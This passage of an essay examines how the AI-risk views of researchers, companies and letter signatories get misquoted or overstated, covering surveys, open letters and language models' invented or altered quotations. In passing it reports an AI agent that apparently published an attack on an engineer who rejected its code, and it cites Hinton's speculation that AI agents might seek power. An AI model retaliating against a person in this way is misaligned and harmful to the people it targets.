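The title caused more misunderstanding. Lifland told AXRP that it had contributed to many people focusing on the date, more than the team had expected, and that some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the authors' median. It had been Kokotajlo's median when work on the first draft began in early 2024. He moved to 2028 two months before publication, but the team kept the year in the story because changing it would have required a great deal of rewriting. At that point, the team could still defend 2027 as roughly the most likely year.

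Another, older reason for the year was that Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The two scenarios have also been confused with each other. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts cited one author's admission that AI propaganda had been less effective than feared. The author replied that he had been talking about the earlier scenario, from 2021, and that *AI 2027* depicted hardly any propaganda by mid-2026.

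Setting a story in the most likely year is defensible, but a title that includes the year leaves out the distribution behind it, and most readers will take the year for a prediction. The group's newest post has the same problem. Its full title ends *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, which omits both the word "likely" and the condition about a slowdown. If AI development does slow down, someone will quote that title as a failed forecast.

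None of this excuses Inc., since no reading of the title produces the end of the world in April.

### Stuart Russell's children

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, is on record as reluctant to give dates. In the book interview *Stuart J. Russell*, Ford asked him when AGI might arrive. Russell replied that it depended on conceptual breakthroughs, "so we can't make any kind of quantitative prediction". He gave the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy in a 1933 speech. Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

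Martin Ford then asked Russell whether he expected AGI in his own lifetime. Russell answered that, "when pressed", he would sometimes say he expected it in his children's lifetime. He called this "hedging a bit", because life-extension technology could stretch that period considerably.

Danny Fortson interviewed Russell for The Times of London when Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) was new. He quotes Russell as expecting superintelligent machines "in my kid's lifetime" and continues, "In other words, the next 70 or 80 years." This is a sensible reading of an ordinary lifetime, and Fortson keeps it outside the quotation marks. Fortson also reports Russell's admission that he is probably wrong. But Fortson supplied the number, and it omits the hedge about longer lives that Russell had explained to Ford. A later writer who credits Russell with predicting superintelligence "in 70 or 80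 years" would turn the end of the period into the expected date, as can happen with Coxon's "end of the decade".

Other interviews contain dates that a careless reader could attach to him:

- In Gulf News' *Will AI rule the world*, a reprint from the Daily Telegraph, he says he knows "some serious, prominent researchers who say we only have five years". The five years are their estimate. Russell thought that at least half a dozen significant steps remained, though he said they could come overnight.
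- In Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, the interviewer, Kurt Andersen, suggests that it might take until the end of the century and asks if that is right. Russell gives no date. He says that perhaps five or ten more breakthroughs are needed, but not a hundred.
- In the same interview he mentions 2029, as the sort of year people get by extrapolating the speed of computers. He calls that reasoning "nonsense".

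*Can artificial superintelligence match its hype* (Dihal, 2020), a review of Russell's *Human Compatible*, retells his story from the book about being misreported. At a World Economic Forum meeting, someone asked him when superintelligence might arrive. He gave his children's lifetime as a loose estimate and stressed that this was "strictly off the record". Less than two hours later, he writes, the Daily Telegraph published an article citing his remarks, with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots.

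By Russell's account, the Telegraph broke a confidence and chose a lurid illustration, but neither is a misattribution if the newspaper reported his estimate as he gave it. The account is his alone. He spoke at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos on 22 January 2015, in a session that *A Brave New World?* (World Economic Forum, 2015) lists as "on the record and webcast live". His book may describe a different occasion, so the listing doesn't contradict him, but it is a reason to write "Russell recalls" until someone compares the article with the session.

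Youth Time's *Will machines overtake humans*, a report from Davos, has a clearer fault. It opens by stating that Russell predicted robots would overtake humans "during the near future", a phrase few people would use for a child's whole lifetime.

### What Anthropic expected by early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House's science and technology office its recommendations for a national AI plan. The company wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It used "powerful AI" to mean systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, which it often calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

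*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a late 2025 post from Redwood Research, reasonably credits the forecast to the company, to Dario Amodei and to his co-founder Jack Clark, who had confirmed something like it that September. The post says that most of Anthropic's employees may not share the forecast. It also uses "AGI" as a loose equivalent for Anthropic's more demanding description.

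The sentence gives two dates but no probability. Redwood Research points out that "we expect" sounds like more than 50%, while Anthropic and Amodei have elsewhere used phrases such as "could" and "pretty well on track", which might mean only more than 25%. The post uses about 50% as a working assumption. That figure is its author's interpretation, so "Anthropic gives a 50% chance of AGI by early 2027" would be a misattribution.

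Amodei's forecasts about programming vary in the same way. Redwood Research reports that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code at some point between June and September 2025, and said that by about March 2026 "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all code. Saying that he "predicted" both would make the later forecast stronger than he made it.

Other parts of the post could also be misattributed to Anthropic. To make the forecast testable, its author lists what powerful AI should be able to do, including virtually all AI research and most white-collar work that people can do remotely. He would count the forecast as clearly false if AI obviously could do none of this by the start of July 2027, a test that Anthropic did not set. He also sketches the progress that Anthropic might expect along the way, including research engineers working five times faster by September 2026. He got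 these steps mainly by compressing the *AI 2027* timeline to 60% of its length. A reader who saw only this list could credit Anthropic with monthly predictions that an outside critic had adapted from another group's story.

The critic's own estimate was about 6%. He made it a year before METR reported faster progress at Anthropic, so it may no longer be his view.

As of December 2026, the forecast date of early 2027 had not yet passed. If powerful AI does not appear on time, how much that counts against the company will depend on the missing probability, since a forecaster should be wrong half the time when giving a 50% chance and three times in four when giving 25%.

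## What a signature, a citation or a survey says about one expert

Anthropic made its forecast for early 2027 as a company, and most of its employees may not share it. Open letters, reference lists and surveys can also lead readers to credit one person with the view of a larger group. A researcher may have signed a text, been cited in its footnotes, or belong to a profession whose members answered a questionnaire. Each of these facts is some evidence of what she thinks, but weaker than her own words.

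### Researchers cited in the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is an open letter dated 22 March 2023. The Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In the first sentence, the Institute wrote that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity", and described this claim as "shown by extensive research". A footnote lists twelve works in support.

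One of the twelve was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of ever larger language models. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the paper's authors accused the people behind the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype". One author, Margaret Mitchell, said the letter took questionable ideas for granted and that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people did not have.

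Those objections are to the letter as a whole, but Emily Bender, another of the authors, objected to the citation itself. In posts quoted in Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, she wrote that the risks had "never been about 'too powerful AI'". The paper was about concentrated power, systems of oppression, and damage to the natural environment and to the supply of information.

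Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, told Reuters that she agreed with some of the letter but not with its use of her work. She had co-written a paper arguing that present-day AI could already influence how people decide about existential threats, among them nuclear war and climate change. In her view, AI could make those dangers worse without being as intelligent as people. Dan Hendrycks, whose work is also in the footnote, stood by the letter.

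Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, replied, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." He said a citation did not mean that the person cited endorsed the letter, or that the Institute agreed with everything that person thought.

Tegmark is right that citing an author doesn't make them a supporter. But his defence is weak even on his own terms, because Bender plainly did not endorse the sentence. He would have been safer claiming only what scholars normally claim when they cite a paper, which is that it contains evidence for the point, whatever its author thinks. On that standard the Institute has a case, since the letter describes existing systems as becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", and both papers document dangers from existing systems. Even so, most readers would take the sentence to mean that the danger comes from the machines' intelligence,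 and both papers attribute it to other causes.

People can also read too much into the objections. Dori-Hacohen's name appears on the May 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which is about human extinction, so it would be wrong to conclude from her complaint that she dismissed that danger.

### Why people signed it

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. The wording is therefore better evidence of what Bengio and Russell thought than of what the other signatories thought. The Institute also acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with the letter "a hundred percent".

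Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked signatories of the open letter calling for a six-month pause why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried*, they wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly all the early ones at their own university. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Almost nobody had signed with much hope of a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

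They signed anyway, mostly to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. All of them thought AI development was moving too fast. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Benjamin Rosman, of the University of the Witwatersrand, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that on average its sentiment matched his own.

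The paper is unclear about how many signatories envisioned extinction. After reporting that almost none of them had much hope of a pause, the students continue, "Nor did a large majority" envision the letter's apocalyptic scenario. Read literally, this allows that a small majority did. The students probably meant that most did not, because they later write that only "a few" shared the letter's existential focus. They give no count in either place, so any percentage based on these passages would be made up.

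The study has other limits, most of which its authors admit. They wrote it for a university course, the sample is small, and only about a quarter of the people they contacted replied. Signatories who felt that the press had misunderstood them may have been more willing to reply. But the interviewees read and approved how the paper presents them, a check that most newspaper profiles lack.

Interviewees who talked about present-day harms did not necessarily reject the larger danger. Vardi said that doomsday "is not upon us", but added that he was not saying whether it was coming. James Koppel, who works on software quality, worried most about existential risk and thought that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build powerful AI. Two other interviewees, Andrew Barto and Phillip Isola, also signed the May statement on extinction.

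Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, signed only the pause letter. He wrote in *The Open Letter Controversy* that many signatories, himself included, worried at least as much about short-term risks. In an interview that Hürriyet Daily News published as *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, he said he was not that concerned about extinction, "at least for now", a qualification the headline omits. He also said that people were building systems they could not control very well, and that this posed "a lot of risks". It would be wrong to list him among those who warned of extinction in March 2023 or to describe him as unworried.

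### People who never signed

Some signatures on the pause letter were fake. Vice found that impersonators had signed the early list as Sam Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, asked the Institute about the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates. Anthony Aguirre, a member of its board, replied that both were fake and that staff had removed them and tightened their checks. Altman's name then reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's was added near the top of the list.

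The forged Altman signature was especially misleading because it made the head of OpenAI seem to demand that his own company stop training its next model. The Institute said that the letter had spread on social media before its planned release, and that someone had added names "incorrectly and maliciously". It stopped displaying new signatures until it could check them. Copies and reports from the first hours may still contain the false names.

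Two months later, Altman and Gates did sign the Statement on AI Risk, whose organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. The claim "Altman signed the AI letter" is therefore true if it refers to this statement, but he did not sign the earlier letter.

### The sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence. In it, the signatories say that the whole world should give priority to reducing "the risk of extinction from AI", as it should to other dangers that threaten whole societies, for example nuclear war and pandemics. More than 350 people had signed the statement when it came out on 30 May 2023, including Hinton, Altman and Demis Hassabis, according to Goudarzi (2023).

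A person who signs that sentence accepts that AI poses some risk of extinction and that reducing it deserves worldwide attention, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She has not given a probability or a date, said that existing systems are dangerous, or called for anyone to pause, slow down or ban anything.

The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the statement, went further in the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which reads "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Readers could easily take "on scale with" to mean that the two dangers are equally likely, which the signed sentence does not imply.

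An invented signatory, Dr. Haas, shows the difference. She sees a 0.5% chance this century that AI kills all 8 billion people, and a 10% chance of a nuclear war that kills 400 million. Her expected number of deaths is the same for both:

- AI: 0.005 × 8 billion = 40 million
- Nuclear war: 0.10 × 400 million = 40 million

Dr. Haas can sincerely give the two dangers equal priority while thinking nuclear war twenty times more likely.

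News outlets mostly stayed close to the statement's text. The New York Times wrote that AI poses a "risk of extinction", and the BBC wrote that it "could lead to extinction". Michigan Public's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed* (2023), which carries an NPR interview, opens with the warning that AI "poses an existential threat to humanity". That is a little stronger than the statement, because a small risk can deserve priority without most people calling it a threat. The interview also shows how much one signatory's concerns can differ from the statement. Scott Niekum, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, talked about false arrests caused by facial recognition, misinformation and more distant catastrophes. He said one reason for the statement was that researchers had neglected safety, regulation and the mitigation of harms "both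 short-term and long-term".

### Bruce Schneier's regret

The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, and the coverage surprised him. Two days after the statement appeared, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He thought AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, was a risk to take seriously but not to panic over, and he had read the statement as saying that. "Clearly I should have focused on the word 'extinction,'" he wrote, adding that he should learn not to sign group statements.

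Schneier's name is still on the list, so a writer might reasonably but wrongly infer that he fears extinction. A writer who knows about his post and repeats the claim without mentioning it is being careless.

It is not known how many others signed in the same spirit. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, three critics of the statement, argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that most signatories believe runaway AI is still some way off and will require a major scientific advance. Schneier quoted this and agreed. But the critics introduced the claim with "we think", and Schneier could vouch only for himself. Their claim is about what hundreds of people believe, so it needs the same kind of evidence as a claim that those people all expect doom.

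There is still a good argument that a signature shows concern about extinction. Schneier's case is memorable because he misread the sentence, and he blamed himself for it, but most people who signed the 22-word statement presumably noticed the word "extinction". Above the text, the Center for AI Safety said the purpose was to make widely known how many experts take some of the most severe risks of advanced AI "seriously". Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* reports that Hendrycks, who directs the Center, called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders and thought it a misconception that there were only "a handful of doomers".

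It is fair to infer from Barto's signature that he takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously, unless he has said otherwise, but not that he thinks AI will probably kill everyone. It would also be unfair to dismiss the signature because he told two students about careless engineering and political manipulation, since people can worry about several things at once.

Journalists can also read too much into reassuring letters. In July 2023 BCS, a British professional body for computing, published a letter whose signatories rejected the nightmare of evil robot overlords. Fortune (2023) wrote that the signatories "strongly disagree" with the "doomsday predictions" of Elon Musk and Sam Altman, but a signature can't show how strongly each signatory disagreed. Altman had described "the bad case" as "lights-out for all of us", which is a worst case and not a prediction.

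### Calls for a ban, and for the means to slow down

The Future of Life Institute made another appeal in October 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence, although its website gives the date as 22 September. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, along with "strong public buy-in". By late 2026 the page showed 134,015 signatures.

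| Text | Claim about danger | Extinction mentioned | Action requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI "can pose profound risks" | No | Pause of at least six months for the largest models |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | There is a risk of extinction worth reducing | Yes | None specified |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | None stated | No | Prohibition until two conditions hold |

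Someone can support the 2025 text without any view on extinction. They may fear unemployment or the power of a few companies, or think that the public should have a say. The Decoder reports some of the signatories' reasons. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that superintelligence could destroy the "operating system of human civilization", and Prince Harry said that AI should serve humanity, not replace it. Neither remark is a forecast that everyone will die. The headline of Harrison Dupré's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* mentions a prohibition but not the two conditions for lifting it, so a signatory who would welcome safe superintelligence seems to oppose it altogether.

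In a more recent letter, from July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, as Fortune (2026) recalled in September. That number is weak support for Jacob Coxon's claim about what the people building AI believe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that employees could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks, or even thinking that it was time to slow down. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the laboratories wanted neutral rules that bound them all, because no company could credibly slow down alone without losing ground to less cautious rivals. An employee might want such rules for that reason and still think extinction very unlikely.

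### What the 2023 survey asked

Surveys avoid one weakness of open letters, because respondents can choose their own number. In the largest survey on this subject, Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, came out in 2024, and a journal published the final version in 2025. Each participant received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Two of the questions had also appeared in a smaller 2022 survey.

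| Stated cause | Time limit | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 149 answers, mean 15.7%, median 5% | 1,321 answers, mean 16.2%, median 5% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 162 answers, mean 20.5%, median 10% | 661 answers, mean 19.4%, median 10% |
| "Future AI advances" | Next 100 years | Not asked | 655 answers, mean 14.4%, median 5% |

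The often-quoted 14.4% is the average of 655 answers, not 2,778, and it covers only the next century. All of the figures include both extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose all power over their lives.

The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. If five researchers answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 54%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16%, close to the real results, though only one of them gave the median and none gave the mean. IFLScience confused the two and reported 5% as the "mean prediction", when the true means were about three times as high.

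The median is also easy to confuse with a share of people. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, which discusses the 2022 results, explains that a median of 5% means the researcher in the middle of the range sees a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. It does not mean that 5% of researchers expect one.

The wording of the question affected the answers. The second question in the table describes a narrower event than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way in which future advances could destroy or disempower humanity. Yet the second question's median was twice as high in both years, perhaps because mentioning loss of control brought a vivid scenario to mind. The difference in medians probably exaggerates the effect, since people like to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, and the means for 2023 are only about three points apart. Even so, comparing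 two researchers' answers requires knowing which question each of them saw.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspected funding from supporters of campaigns about existential risk had influenced the survey's framing. Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, answered that it was important to find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. The effect of question wording is a stronger reason for caution than the source of the money, which doesn't show that the questions were biased.

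### "Half of AI researchers"

The best-known claim drawn from these surveys is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* traces it back from two prominent versions. Tristan Harris, who campaigns on the effects of technology, gave one on his website and named people's "inability to control AI" as the cause of the extinction. Tegmark gave the other in a TIME article, leaving out that cause.

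Both versions come from the second question in the 2022 survey. The organisers contacted 4,271 researchers, 738 responded, and 162 answered that question. Their median answer was 10%, so at least 81 people gave a figure of 10% or more. The slogan turns this group into "half of AI researchers". It also narrows "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to extinction, and it uses the question that produced the higher median.

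The critic then makes too much of the small number. Upcarta's article calls 162 out of 4,271 a response rate of 4%, which sounds as if 96% of researchers declined to answer the question. Most participants did not answer that version, and many never saw it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers say that respondents answered nearly all the normal questions they saw. They add that 95% of the people who answered anything in 2023 reached the final page, so pessimists could hardly have skewed the result by staying while others gave up. That reply doesn't cover the researchers who ignored the invitation, who were 83% of those contacted in 2022. Nobody knows whether they were more or less worried than the rest.

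A weaker version of the slogan has better support. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 48% of those who answered a broader question gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". In 2023, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. "Half of AI researchers" is near the top of that range and includes people who never replied. It would be about right to say that roughly four or five in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

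### From the average to one researcher

None of these results shows what a particular researcher thinks. In the same 2022 survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%. Someone who attributes "at least 10%" to a randomly chosen respondent will be wrong about half the time. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a later survey of AI experts, starts from the observation that prominent researchers hold "dramatically different views" of the danger.

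An average also describes only the group surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from the one that gave the 5% median. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, the survey took place more than two years after the earlier one, and its question was worded slightly differently and offered fixed ranges as answers. An AI researcher in the audience belonged to two groups whose medians differed by a factor of about ten, and neither median was her own answer.

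Yann LeCun and Dan Hendrycks are both AI researchers, but they are near opposite ends of Wikipedia's P(doom) table. The median of 5% is far above LeCun's estimate and far below Hendrycks's.

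## How language models come to misattribute claims

People made nearly all the errors described so far, but language models learn from pages that contain those errors and also produce new ones. A model may repeat a common misquotation, make up a quotation, drop a qualification from a summary or attribute one speaker's words to another. If it searches the web, it may rely on an inaccurate page. It may also accept a false premise in a user's question, or present a view as current when the person has since abandoned it.

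The evidence comes from tests with news questions, scientific articles and simple factual statements. None of these tests measured how often models misreport what people have said about AI risk. Applying the results to claims about what Geoffrey Hinton or Dario Amodei said is therefore an inference, and the percentages are not error rates for such claims.

### Guessing what someone said or wrote

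Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible title and a year, but both were wrong in every case. An invented title is a misattribution because it credits Kalai with a text he didn't write.

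Their explanation begins with pretraining. A model can learn facts that follow patterns, such as spellings, from examples, but other facts are arbitrary. Nothing else about a person predicts their birthday, so a model that has not learned the date can only produce a plausible guess.

Kalai and colleagues prove a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts. Let N be the number of training examples, and let sr, the singleton rate, be the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. Let m be the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies, which pretraining tends to keep small. Then, with at least 99% probability, the model's error rate satisfies:

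err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate matters because the number of facts seen only once indicates how many the model has never seen. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the minimum error rate approaches 20% as the training data grows. With a million examples, the third term is still about 12 percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum is about 8%.

Hinton's figure of 10–20% appears on many pages, while few mention the one-year limit on Shane Legg's estimate. A model is therefore more likely to get Hinton's number right than Legg's time limit. But a researcher's estimate is less arbitrary than a birthday, and a model that has learned that Eliezer Yudkowsky is pessimistic and Yann LeCun is not can guess accordingly. Such a guess fits the person's reputation, so readers have little reason to doubt it.

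Companies train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about Dr. Varga's figure. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing scores 0.3 on average and abstaining scores 0.

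They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then beats abstaining only if p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t. At a threshold of 50% the penalty is one point, so the guess about Dr. Varga scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and abstaining is better.

Invention is avoidable under this theory. For example, a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and replied "I don't know" to any other question, would never hallucinate.

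### Invented and altered quotations

In a BBC test published in February 2025, journalists gave OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity access to the BBC's website and asked them about the news. Nieman Lab reports that 13% of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles differed from the original or did not appear in the article.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then ran a larger test with the BBC. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 standard questions to the free versions of the same four assistants in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers. Of the 1,053 that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least. Because the 12% is a share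 of answers and the BBC's 13% is a share of quotations, comparing them does not show whether the assistants' quoting improved.

One question was about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham. The BBC had quoted Sharon Graham, the head of the union, saying that her members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation". Perplexity's answer changed these phrases to "drastic pay reductions" and "without any compensation", but kept them in quotation marks and attributed them to her. The answer also included two quotations, one attributed to the union and one to the city council, that the BBC's evaluator could not find anywhere.

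Graham's altered sentence means much the same as her real one, so it might pass the majority's test in the Masson case, but it fails Justice White's. A model generates the words inside quotation marks in the same way as the words outside them, so a paraphrase can appear where readers expect the speaker's exact words, unless something else in the system copies or checks the text.

The broadcasters had a stake in the results, since they were rating answers based on their own journalism and one of them, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI over copyright. Among answers that included quotations, the share with significant errors also varied from 2% to 25% between organisations, perhaps partly because some raters were stricter. Still, the rating of quotations is one of the less subjective ones, because anyone can compare a quotation with its source.

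Professional journalists can also pass on a model's wording as a quotation. On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer. An AI agent had apparently published an attack on him after he rejected its code. Techdirt reproduces Shambaugh's complaint that the article's quotations from his blog "were not written by me, never existed". Ars Technica retracted the article in an *Editor's Note* (2026), citing "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool".

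Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* quotes a post in which Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible, explained the error. He wrote that he was working from bed with a fever and tried an experimental tool, based on Anthropic's Claude Code, that was meant to extract passages word for word. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT why and "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words". He said that people had written the article's text and that his co-author had no part in the error. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* also reports his dismissal.

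This account comes from Edwards himself, and it doesn't explain how the paraphrase ended up in quotation marks. ChatGPT may have presented it as a quotation, or he may have mistaken it for one. An editor could have checked Shambaugh's actual words, which were on a public blog. Ars Technica reviewed its recent work and found no other cases.

### Mistakes that many pages repeat

When Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, its answer quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling the American measures a "stupid trade war". According to the EBU, Trudeau said "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and Radio-Canada's evaluator thought this was probably the origin of the misquotation. That explanation is reasonable but unconfirmed, because the evaluator could not trace how the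 answer arose.

Large models rarely make mistakes about facts that their training text states often, according to Kalai and colleagues. This helps with quotations only if the popular version is correct. The forecast that *Life* attributed to Marvin Minsky will appear in a model's training text far more often than his denial.

Kalai and colleagues note that models copy errors from their training data, but that later training removes some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It may remove fewer misquotations, because a misquoted remark may have one correction or none, while many pages refute a famous conspiracy theory.

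The coverage of Jacob Coxon's posts is a more hopeful case, because it included his exact words as well as the altered headlines. Whether a model trained on it reproduces his words or the headlines may depend on the question and on how often other pages copied the headlines alone.

### Qualifications lost in summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts behind them. They used 200 abstracts, half of them medical, and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a conclusion:

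- It drops a limit on who or what the result covers, so that a finding about some patients becomes one about patients in general.
- It changes the past tense to the present, so that "was associated with" becomes "is associated with".
- It turns a description into a recommendation.

Each of these changes can also occur in reports about AI risk. "Some researchers fear" can become "researchers fear", "Dr. Varga said in 2024" can become "Dr. Varga says", and a warning can become a call for a ban.

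Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion by these criteria. The table shows how many summaries had one when the prompt asked only for a summary. Each company's models are listed from oldest to newest.

| Company | Summaries with broad conclusions, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 34, GPT-4 Turbo 50, ChatGPT-4o 65, ChatGPT-4.5 41 |
| Meta | LLaMA 2 70B 51, LLaMA 3.3 70B 89 |
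| Anthropic | Claude 2 19, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek 46 |

Peters and Chin-Yee describe LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the originals to contain broad conclusions. That figure is an odds ratio from a statistical model, and reading it as a ratio of percentages would overstate the finding. Broad conclusions appeared in 89% of the summaries and 20% of the originals, so they were about four and a half times as common in the summaries.

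The paper recommends Claude because none of its versions differed significantly from the originals. The evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is thin, though. Its 40 broad summaries fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.064), while ChatGPT-4.5's 41 just met it (p = 0.047). Claude's figures also rose with each version.

Adding the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies" to the prompt roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models that received it. The number of broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the one exception. Broad conclusions were less common at a lower temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

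For the full articles, the researchers had summaries written by medical experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts were writing for other doctors, so they set a high standard. Petroc Sumner's study of university press releases suggests that other human writers would have done worse.

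The EBU collected two cases closer to a risk forecast. In one, after an earthquake in Myanmar, a model used by the US Geological Survey gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini's answer to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE was that the Survey had estimated the toll "could exceed 10,000". The answer kept the source and the word "could" but omitted the probability. A similar summary of Evan Hubinger's post would keep "could kill all humans" and omit the 10%.

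In the other case, ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. Scientists had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and they found that climate change had intensified 25 of those. That is 86% of the events investigated, whereas ChatGPT's answer implied 11%. A model could make the same mistake with an AI survey, where thousands of people are invited and a few hundred answer the question reported in the news.

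A Paris university's worksheet, *‘Godfather of AI’ predicts it will take over the world* (2025), includes a small example involving Hinton. The worksheet takes its title from a British radio interview in January 2025 and prints ChatGPT-4o's summary of the full transcript. In the summary, Hinton "speculates" that AI agents "might prioritize obtaining power" and could gradually persuade people to give up control.

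In the title Hinton "predicts" a takeover, but in the summary he only "speculates," which commits him to very little. The worksheet prints only the summary and links to the recording, so a student who reads the page can't tell which verb is fairer. The summary also gives no probability or date for a takeover, and the student can't tell whether Hinton gave none or ChatGPT left them out. The summary ends with the claim that it "captures the essence" of his concerns, which a model can write whether or not it is true.

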